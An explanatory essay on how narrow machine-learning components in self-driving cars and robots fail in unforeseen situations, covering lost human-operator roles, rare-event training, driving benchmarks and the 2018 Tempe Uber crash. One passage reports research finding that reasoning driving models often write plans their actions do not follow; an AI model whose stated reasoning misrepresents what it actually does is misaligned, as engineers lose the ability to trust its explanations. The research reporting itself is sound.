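# Hazards from the limited generalisation of narrow AI in safety-critical autonomous systems

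## What narrow machine learning is and what human operators used to supply

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect many thousands of images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers closely match the marks. The resulting program can only find pedestrians. A narrow machine learning system is one trained this way for a single task or a small family of tasks, with no general understanding to fall back on. A self-driving car or a mobile robot may have several such components, for finding objects, judging distances or working out where the machine is.

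Generalisation is how well a trained system performs on inputs that were not in its training data. An autonomous vehicle depends on it constantly, because its camera never captures the same image twice. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) warns that a model with no errors on its training data may still err on new images, and that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the range of its training data.

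An autonomous system is a machine that acts in the physical world for long periods without a person intervening or supervising. The engineering society SAE grades the autonomy of road vehicles from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 4, the car drives without needing a person to step in, but only under set conditions. These conditions make up the operational design domain, the stated places, weather, speeds and traffic the system was built for, such as dry motorways in daylight.

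### A robot waiter, and everything else in the café

Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain the difficulty with a robot that serves drinks. Its mission is to deal with customers and to set glasses down on tables and pick them up again. But a café may also contain a hole in the floor, children with no interest in ordering anything, somebody's pet, or a guide dog. Meeting one of these is a non-mission interaction, an encounter with something in the surroundings that has nothing to do with the assigned task. The robot has to get it right all the same. (The example comes from work on a method for finding such encounters systematically, which Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, had tried out on small robotics problems.)

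A machine as simple as this robot can illustrate the basic terms of safety engineering. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, such as a scald or a broken ankle. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. If the robot rolls forward with a pot of coffee without detecting what is in front of it, that is a hazard, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether, for example, a toddler is sitting there. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Suppose the robot bumps a customer's shin once a month and scalds a child once in twenty years. The engineer has to weigh both, and the scald may well be the greater risk even though it is rarer. No machine has zero risk, so a system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting.

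Functional safety is the established discipline of working out how the parts of a system can fail and keeping those failures from causing harm. For the waiter, engineers would consider what happens if a brake sticks, a bumper switch stops working or the control software crashes. This approach has worked very well for aircraft and railways. It does not cover the guide dog, because the robot can run over the dog's tail without any part failing. If the training images contained no dogs lying down, the robot may fail to detect one. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that a systematic omission in the training examples is likely to reappear as an omission in behaviour. Engineers call such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or in the system's performance that can cause harm without any part failing.

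Contextual judgement means using general knowledge of people, objects and purposes to decide what to do when no rule or habit fits. A human waiter hired to carry drinks uses it to step round a dog. Employers don't mention dogs, toddlers or holes in the floor in the job description, and don't need to, because the waiter already knows that small children change direction without warning, that a dog in a harness is working, and that the puddle by the ice machine will still be there on the way back.

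### How engineers came to rely on the operator

Harper and Caleb-Solly report that design engineers often overlook non-mission interactions. For most machines this has done limited damage, because either a human operator supervised the machine or somebody constrained its surroundings so that few surprises remained. For example, a driver can respond to a football rolling into the road, and a fence keeps stray visitors away from a factory robot.

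The reliance on operators seldom appears in design documents. Safety engineers traditionally follow the V-model, which runs from requirements down to detailed design and back up through testing at each level. The National Academies committee concedes that neither this model nor its more iterative successors captures people's role in creating and preventing harm well. For example, car safety has always depended on drivers realising that a ball rolling into the road probably has a child behind it, but unlike a requirement for a brake, this expectation has no owner, number or test.

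Commercial aviation acknowledges its reliance on human operators more openly than most industries. A US working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, PARC/CAST (2013), studied how crews use the automated systems that manage an aircraft's path. Its first finding was that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Regulators sometimes make this reliance explicit when they approve a new kind of operation. They may accept equipment of lower precision or lower assurance if a pilot can compensate, for instance by checking the aircraft's position on a map before take-off where no automatic update exists. Because some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, the industry also expects pilots to check the selected pattern against other information, which may be on a different chart from the one in use.

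In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) explain that operators fill in whatever the designers failed to identify or consider, and that more complex systems leave more to fill in. They borrow a distinction between work as imagined, which is what the procedures prescribe, and work as done. One comparison of the two used the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% fully kept to the published arrival procedure, even with an allowance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. The tracks do not show why crews and controllers departed from the procedure. Some may have been avoiding storms, and some procedures may fit the traffic badly. But the figure does show that the written procedure is a poor guide to what keeps aircraft apart. US regulations also let a pilot in an emergency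 break any of the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

### Seven jobs for a person

Operators may do work that nobody has written down, so an engineer who wants to remove them needs a list of it. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009), Alexander, Herbert and Kelly list seven roles, mainly with military drones in mind. They say that an analysis that ignores any of these roles will miss some of the risk. The café examples below are illustrative.

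| Role | What the person does | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Stands by and intervenes when problems arise | Presses the stop button |
| Doing what the machine cannot | Supplies a capability that engineers could not automate | Loads awkward glasses onto the tray |
| Necessary general intelligence | Interprets, judges and improvises | Sees that a customer is choking and clears the aisle |
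| Mediator and liaison | Explains the machine to people, and people to the machine | Tells a customer why the robot has stopped |
| Maintainer | Keeps the machine in working order | Wipes milk off the camera |
| Peer | Shares the space and predicts what the machine will do | Carries plates along the same aisle |
| Rescuer | Recovers the machine when it is stuck | Drags it out of the fire exit |

Several of these roles remain when the operator is removed, and some become more dangerous. Alexander and colleagues cite a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone, a task they say planners often ignore. The machine must also be predictable to people who act as its peers. A car alone on an empty road could safely drive on either side, but people can share the road with it only if it keeps to the side they expect, so designers may have to give up some performance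 for predictability.

The third role is the hardest to replace. Alexander and colleagues argue, from research on how people work, that following a procedure in real conditions takes "significant leaps of interpretation and judgement". Many people, including some safety engineers, instead think of an operator as someone who follows procedures with a certain error rate, which lets an analyst treat the person as one more component. Alexander and colleagues call this model "quite wrong". For example, the waiter might be instructed to wait if the aisle is blocked, then go round. Someone has to decide whether a man gesturing while standing half in the aisle is blocking it, how long to wait, and whether going round includes squeezing behind a woman with a walking stick. Another rule could settle each of these questions, but it would also need interpreting. Resilience engineering, a school of safety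 research, goes further and holds that safety in complex systems comes only from improvisation beyond any possible procedure. The case for keeping general intelligence on the list does not depend on this much stronger claim.

The 2009 paper's judgement that AI research was nowhere near a general solution has dated. The National Academies committee now describes models, trained on internet-scale text and images, that are far broader in scope than anything before them. It also says this breadth makes it harder to specify the conditions in which such a model is safe to use. The paper's older observation still applies to narrow systems. Each new component adds one capability, such as identifying objects or fixing a position, and together these capabilities do not amount to a waiter's common sense.

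### How often operators rescue the situation

The best numbers come from airliners. PARC/CAST drew on audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the threats that arise and how the crew responds. Across 9,155 flights worldwide, they recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally made and entered into the flight computer.

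Most malfunctions have a checklist. The human contribution is clearest when there is none, or when several apply at once. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, which investigators called unprecedented. The crew kept the aircraft under control and its wings level until it hit the ground. A year later a US Airways Airbus lost thrust in both engines after striking a flock of birds. No training scenario had prescribed a response, and the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. US accident investigators concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable outcome, better than trying to reach an airport.

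Safety specialists often repeat that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, combined that claim with the estimate that pilots manage malfunctions on 20% of flights. He calculated that, over ten years of worldwide jet traffic, pilots intervened to keep a flight safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributed. Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a NASA webinar, lays out the arithmetic. From 2007 to 2016 there were 244 million departures and 388 accidents. If 80% of the accidents involved human error, that makes 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights without an accident, that makes about 48.8 million. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives the ratio.

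The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every flight with a malfunction as a rescue, and many of those malfunctions would have harmed nobody if the crew had done nothing. A more cautious reading of these figures is that pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if they avert one on more than about one in 157,000 of the flights with a malfunction. That threshold looks low, and it leaves out everything else crews deal with, from storms to other people's mistakes. It also assumes that every accident involving human error would have been avoided without the human, which favours the machine. Kramer and colleagues at NASA noted in 2017 that little or no quantitative data existed on how many accidents crews avert, so whether crews meet the threshold is still a matter of judgement. Barshi also offers a larger ratio, of 628,865 to one, by crediting people with every flight that did not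 end in an accident, but this does not measure what the people on board did.

The data are missing partly because rescues look like ordinary work. Pilots and controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to routine disturbances was part of the job and hardly worth reporting. Airlines record large amounts of flight data but tend to examine only the flights that crossed a safety limit. Experiments can supply some of what these records miss. Kramer's team used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to compare how two-pilot crews, reduced crews and single pilots dealt with six abnormal events, including a hydraulic leak. More recently, Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues (2025) published flight simulator data in *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* so that other researchers could help measure how pilots adapt. This measurement is still at an early stage, and it covers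 professionals whom airlines select, train and usually put to work in pairs. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a car driver adapts at the end of a long shift, and a worse one for the only waiter working on a Saturday night.

### What operators do badly

Operators also cause accidents. The PARC/CAST group found that manual handling errors were a factor in over 60% of the 26 accident reports it reviewed, though it had picked those accidents for their bearing on the control of the flight path. In the cockpit audits, crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Instructors and airlines also feared that pilots who mostly watch automation lose the skill to fly by hand, although few could offer direct evidence.

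People who supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention lose vigilance. Although Alexander and colleagues value human judgement, they therefore warn against relying on the operator to prevent every hazard. They advise analysing the system first without anyone whose only role is safety, then adding human duties only where the need is clear. This at least shows the analyst how much the design relies on the operator.

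In its 2016 plans for air taxis, Uber argued that because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, full autonomy was the quickest way to the safest operation. Holbrook and colleagues reply that any safety estimate for an autonomous system is incomplete until its makers understand what people had been contributing. The objection is sound whether or not pilots are better than machines. Accident counts include operators' errors but not the accidents operators prevented, so the counts cannot show how much safety would be lost by removing them. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) describes a related danger in systems that keep human operators, where a design meant to protect the system from human error can also leave people unable to step in when the machine is wrong.

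If the café owner replaces the waiter with a robot, somebody will still wipe its camera, and a customer can probably be persuaded to drag it out of the doorway. It is harder to replace the waiter's ability to notice a child under the table. The designers can try to build that ability into the robot, give the task to a person watching remotely, or keep children out of the café. They may also fail to realise that noticing the child was part of the waiter's job. Removing a human operator therefore raises the question of who or what will do this kind of work.

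## Why learned components fail in unforeseen situations

What a component learns from training depends on how often each situation appears in the examples. A robot waiter trained on many images may still fail to notice a child under a café table, because children sit under tables much less often than customers sit at them.

### What training optimises

The internal numbers that training adjusts are the component's parameters. Training starts from parameters that give poor answers and improves them in small steps. At each step, the procedure takes a batch of examples and compares the component's answers with the correct ones. Each answer gets a loss, a number that is larger the worse the answer is. The procedure then calculates which small change to the parameters would lower the average loss on the batch, makes that change and moves on to the next batch. Over many steps, this approximately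 solves the following problem:

Choose θ to minimise (1/n) × [L(θ, x₁) + L(θ, x₂) + … + L(θ, xₙ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x₁ to xₙ are the n training examples, and L(θ, x) is the loss on example x. The formula selects the parameters that minimise the average loss over this sample. Each situation is therefore weighted by how often it occurs in the sample, regardless of how much harm it could do, and situations outside the sample have no weight.

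A rare situation has little effect on a component's average training loss. Suppose an engineer has a million road images, ten of which show a loose horse, and the component has a high loss of 5 on each of those ten. Handling them perfectly would lower the average loss by only 10 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00005. Reducing the loss on every ordinary image by 0.001 would lower the average about twenty times as much, though it would make no noticeable difference on the road. With batches of 100 images, only about one batch in a thousand would contain a horse.

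Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this problem accounts for much of the slow progress on self-driving cars. The "curse" is that dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They split training examples into critical ones, which carry the useful signal, and ordinary ones, whose effects on the model's parameters average out to zero but still add noise. If one example in a million is critical, the variance of the noise in each training step is at least a million times what it would be if training used only the critical examples.

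The proof assumes that a single example of either kind shifts the parameters by about the same amount, which Liu and Feng think most plausible early in training. The split is also idealised, since a car does learn something about braking from ordinary driving. Even so, the argument explains why training on another million miles of quiet motorway driving may do little for safety.

The obvious remedy is to train on critical events, which according to Liu and Feng must include near misses as well as crashes. Somebody also has to recognise these events in the recordings, and a great many are possible. If a road scene had just ten features with ten possible values each (again, illustrative numbers), there would be ten billion combinations. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the argument from cars to robots and medical devices.

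### Cues that hold only in the sample

A low average loss does not show that a component relies on the right cues. If two cues always occur together in the training examples, either one is enough to produce the right answers, and the component may come to depend on the wrong one.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether learned driving models depend on familiar scenes. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scene and the other a changed version of it, drawn from 17 new kinds of scene. All seven models tested did worse on the changed routes, where their success rates were on average 22.8% lower, relative to the familiar routes.

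The roadworks scenes show most clearly how a model can come to depend on cues that worked in training. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, scored 100 out of 100 at ordinary roadworks but 0 when the cones were removed and the large warning sign was left in place. In training, "change lanes at the cones" had worked as well as "go round whatever is blocking the lane". PlanT also swerved round a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because cones stand in similar places. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

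A learned component may give no sign that its output is unreliable when it meets a situation unlike those it was trained on. A typical image classifier gives each of its labels a score and scales the scores to add up to 100%. If no label means "none of these", the classifier still divides the full 100% among its existing labels when shown an unfamiliar object, and one label may get nearly all of it. Training corrects misplaced confidence only on the examples in the training data.

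Engineers can adjust a component's confidence scores to match how often it is right, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that this cannot recover a hazard the model never represented. Their example is a car turning left across traffic while something, such as a parked vehicle, hides a pedestrian. If the model's internal summary of the scene leaves out the hidden space, no later risk calculation can account for the pedestrian. Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore requires separate methods.

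### Three ways for a situation to be new

Learned components can fail when they encounter an unfamiliar object. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the lane with large, plainly visible obstacles that CARLA's standard scenes lack, and the four strongest models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one case, TransFuser++'s lidar recorded the obstacle clearly, but the model did not mark it as an object. When animals replaced pedestrians, two of the models performed better with deer and zebras, whose legs somewhat resemble human legs, than with pigs and crocodiles.

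In other cases every object is familiar, but their combination changes what they mean. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a review of research up to 2024, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues compare waiting in a traffic queue with being stuck in a procession. Both involve a line of slow-moving road users, but a driver who recognises a procession knows that it may not clear at the next green light. In *Fail2Drive*, a small group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane. A model called SimLingo had learned to follow slow vehicles, but it hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

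The researchers also put up a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from nearly 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path into the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle pictured there.

Some situations also call for breaking a rule or coming to an arrangement with someone else. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car waiting at a red light as an out-of-control truck approaches from behind. Driving through the light might be the safest option, depending on who is crossing. Careful drivers seldom run red lights, so examples of their driving contain very few cases where doing so was right.

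Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes a real incident in which a truck backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle could not reverse, and the two collided.

*Fail2Drive* tests whether a driving model can depart from its usual behaviour when a scene requires it. In some scenes, vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the right response was to stop and wait. In one of these, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. The four models' scores fell by an average of 53.6% in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, including the blocked roads, walls and pedestrians, compared with 7.2% in scenes that only required slowing or stopping for something that looked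 different. In these tests, choosing the right action was harder for the models than detecting that something was there.

### Cummings's four levels

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, explains such failures by dividing behaviour into four levels, each involving more uncertainty than the last. Her scheme extends one that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983.

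| Level | What it involves | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practised, automatic movement | Keeping between the lane lines |
| Rule | Choosing and following a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to form a plan | Working out that a sign half hidden by leaves is a stop sign |
| Expertise | Judgement when no rule settles the matter | Deciding what to do when several signs conflict |

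Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory or sensor data. Top-down reasoning uses expectations and experience to fill in what is missing. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible pieces bottom-up and infers the rest top-down. Skill depends mostly on bottom-up reasoning, while knowledge and expertise, the top two levels, need far more top-down reasoning. These two levels are roughly where a human waiter uses contextual judgement.

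Cummings's central claim is that machine learning "fundamentally lacks" top-down reasoning. It can therefore do well at the skill level, on sunny days and well-marked roads, but becomes brittle as uncertainty grows. She doubts that more data will fix this. Engineers can collect pictures of signs hidden by branches, but each new sensor or condition may require another set, which she compares to plugging a dyke with a finger. She also rejects the popular proposal to combine learned components with hand-written rules, because rules cannot handle great uncertainty either.

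### What has happened to her claims since

Cummings's claim that a traffic sign partly hidden by vegetation was "impossible to interpret for a computer vision algorithm" is out of date. *Fail2Drive* covered parts of simulated stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures, and three of the four strongest models were unaffected. SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped too far back from the line, although it still recognised the signs. The tests did not use leaves or real signs, so they do not show how well cars cope with real vegetation.

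She also judged driverless cars to be at the prototype stage, and Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that no Level 4 car was commercially available yet. In 2026, Wagner, Taş and colleagues cited the company Waymo as an example of self-driving cars in service across different regions, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

The same work offers better evidence against her claim about top-down reasoning, because it tests models with broad general knowledge. A vision-language model learns from large collections of images and text, and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model also produces a movement, such as a path for a car to follow. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they produce the movement. Such a model might have been trained on text about funeral processions even if no camera car has ever filmed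 one.

Wagner and colleagues recorded 1,000 unusual road scenes over two years, including closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. They tested models on these scenes as published, without training them on the scenes first. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with at most 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the route instruction. UniAD and DMAD, two driving models that do not reason in words, averaged 3.29 and 3.52. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, two general-purpose models with no special training in driving, averaged 4.05 and 4.18. Alpamayo 2, a reasoning model that NVIDIA built for driving, had the best result, 5.06.

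That result is hard to explain if machine learning can use only patterns from the task it trained on. General knowledge seems to have helped the models with scenes that dedicated driving models handled less well. But reasoning did not guarantee a better score. AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons in words, averaged only 3.13. The scores are also low in absolute terms. A typical path was safe but did not follow the instruction.

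Cummings also reported that machine learning had failed to recognise visual illusions such as the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of notched circles and angles in which people see a triangle that is not drawn. For driving, the ability to distinguish a picture of a road from a real road matters more, and the four models that failed at the wall could not do this.

### Teaching a model to reason about rare scenes

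Wagner's team tested existing models unchanged, while Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *nuReasoning* how much training on rare scenes would help. With the self-driving company Motional, they assembled 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from drives in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A clip qualified only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for instance by braking or giving way. A vision-language model first rated the difficulty of candidate clips from 1 to 10. Human experts checked only those rated 5 or above, so they never saw difficult scenes that the model had wrongly rated below 5. They accepted about 82% of the clips they checked.

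Each clip has three kinds of written reasoning, which cover where things are and how they are moving, why the driver made the decision, and what might have happened if the driver had decided differently. The researchers used these to test models on more than 16,000 questions.

Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 54.9% of the multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and 38.3% of those about alternative actions. After training on the clips, a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 74.4% and 83.4%. These results bear on another of Cummings's claims, that developing alternative plans, "even simple ones", was beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. A trained model can now often judge whether an alternative would be safe, at least in multiple-choice questions.

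The models are much worse at predicting exactly what will happen. They had to predict how an object would move over the next five seconds, and a prediction counted as correct if its average error was within a metre. Almost no predictions were correct, before or after training.

The second part of the benchmark tests planning. A planned path gets a score from 0 to 100, made up as follows:

Score = C × D × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human driver)

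C is the score for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, and D is the score for staying on the drivable road. The rest of the score is multiplied by both, so a path that gets zero on either gets zero overall, however smooth it is. The researchers also built their own model, nuVLA, and trained versions of it that differed only in the reasoning they learned from.

| Model | Reasoning in its training on these clips | Planning score | Average distance from the human driver's path |
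|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Not trained on them | 50.45 | 2.93 m |
| UniAD | None | 55.65 | 2.05 m |
| DiffusionDrive | None | 57.86 | 1.93 m |
| AutoVLA | Decisions | 59.05 | 2.06 m |
| nuVLA | None | 64.98 | 1.94 m |
| nuVLA | Decisions | 70.91 | 1.68 m |
| nuVLA | All three kinds | 73.09 | 1.56 m |

Reasoning examples therefore added about eight points to the same model on the same clips. The gain did not depend on any reasoning during driving, because the models in the table write nothing while they drive. Another version, trained to write out its decision and reasons before planning, scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the version that writes nothing, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds.

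### A stricter test

The *nuReasoning* score gives half its weight to how closely a path resembles the human driver's, but a path can be close to the human's and still be dangerous. For example, moving half a metre to the left might be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a cyclist. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem called FluidTest. Annotators compare the model's path with an expert driver's in the same scene and judge whether the model's path adds any of 32 unsafe behaviours taken from California's driver handbook.

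The team tested three planners on 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Poutine builds on a vision-language model, and the team reconstructed it because nobody had released the original. RAP is an older type of driving model, and VMA is the team's own. Poutine's paths added a threat in 65% of scenes, VMA's in 53% and RAP's in 51%. The order reversed for average distance from the expert's path, with Poutine closest at 2.44 metres and RAP furthest at 2.62.

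Annotators were told to count any plausible future risk, and many of the threats were instances of poor driving quality, so these figures do not mean that the cars would have crashed in half the scenes. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's, which is still high for a driverless car. The labels should also be read with caution, because three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed with one another much better than the two outsiders did. The comparison shows that a planner can include a vision-language model without being safer in rare scenes, but it covers only two published planners and cannot show that planners with such models are less safe in general.

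### Does broader training supply the missing judgement?

Optimists argue that Cummings described a shortage of general knowledge, which broader training is now making up. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. NVIDIA trained a vision-language-action model on driving clips with explanations that link each decision to its causes, such as slowing because a pedestrian is stepping out. It then rewarded the model for sound reasoning, good paths and actions that matched its reasoning. Compared with a version that only planned paths, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

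*BLUE* (2026) describes a method that helps driving models make better use of language. The method raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed *Fail2Drive* routes from 55% to 59%.

Sceptics reply that broader training moves the failures elsewhere. One resulting failure may be that a model's actions don't match its written reasoning. Wagner and colleagues compared the actions described in ten reasoning models' written reasoning with the path that followed. Even the most consistent model carried out everything it had written in only about half of the scenes, and the least consistent did so in 3%. A model might write that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, but then continue straight at the same speed.

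For eight of the ten models, feeding the written actions into a simple model of a car's motion produced better driving than the models produced themselves. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose own driving was better than their written plans. Their driving fully matched their reasoning in only 16% and 14% of scenes, respectively, although NVIDIA had rewarded the earlier Alpamayo-R1 for consistency.

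Other experiments suggest that a driving model's written reasoning often has little effect on its driving. When Wagner's team removed the reasoning from four driving models, the quality of their paths hardly changed. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports the same for models its researchers trained themselves, although removing information about the car's own motion and route made a large difference. An engineer who reads a model's explanation after a near miss may therefore be reading reasoning that did not affect how the car drove. *Alpamayo-R1* also warns that a model trained only to imitate explanations may give causes that are not in the scene.

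A model trained on rare scenes can also do worse on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues used NAVSIM, a separate driving benchmark, to test a nuVLA model trained on their rare clips, and it scored 72.73. A version trained on NAVSIM's own data scored 81.95 there, but only 52.63 on the rare clips. The two datasets use different sensors and scoring, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but neither model did equally well on both datasets.

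General knowledge and reasoned examples improve driving models in rare scenes, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that machine learning cannot use context at all. But the improvements are in average scores, and a model with a better average can still fail badly in a situation that nobody thought to include. It may also fail while writing a sensible account of what it should do.

The situation in Cummings's strongest example, the shuttle and the reversing truck, remains largely untested. *nuReasoning* replays the recorded movements of other road users, and the tests by Wagner's and Sun's teams also score a path without letting anyone respond to it, so a truck driver cannot see the car hesitate and wave it back. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, warn that better accuracy in tests like these does not necessarily mean safer driving once the car's actions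 affect what happens next. A developer who says a model can negotiate should therefore show how it behaves when other road users react to it.

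## Accidents and incidents in service

Accidents on public roads show how a machine behaves around people who can react to it, which tests on recorded traffic cannot show. But a machine's error in an unusual situation can have any of several causes. If a robot waiter runs over a dog's tail, the cause may be a gap in its training images, which would be a failure of generalisation. Or its engineers may have written a rule that assumes animals always get out of the way, in which case the software did exactly what they intended and the gap was in the specification. Or somebody may have confused metres with feet in the braking code, an ordinary software error that sooner or later would also have hurt a customer standing in plain view.

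An investigator needs the machine's logs, its design documents and some knowledge of its training data to find out which of these happened. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, federal investigators published extensive details of the logs and the design. For most of the 2026 incidents, the public has only the manufacturer's short descriptions.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber was testing with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was at the wheel, and the road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental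 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The driving system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, then labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted where an object would go from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its label. For example, the system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its past positions and treated it as newly detected.

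| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
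| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the positions that showed she was moving. When a label lasted long enough for the system to collect some positions again, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle typically does.

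The system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system assigned no goal to such pedestrians. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

A driver looking at the same scene from a hundred metres away might also have been unsure whether the shape was a cyclist or a pedestrian. But a competent driver would have slowed down before working that out, because something was moving steadily from the left towards the driver's lane. The investigators returned to the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the car's dark video. They concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

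The car had time as well. At 3.9 seconds it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 metres per second. The steady braking needed to stop within a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

20² ÷ (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 metres per second squared

Uber's system could brake at up to 7. It did not use this capacity because, by its own predictions, nothing was in the way.

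### Why the car did not brake at the end

The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a separate design feature then delayed braking. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than a set limit. It had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver got no warning when the delay began.

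If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The design did not allow hard braking just to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

This left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. Six seconds before impact, she began looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. In the half hour or so that the car had been moving on public roads, she had looked there 34% of the time. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

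Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so real results might have been worse.

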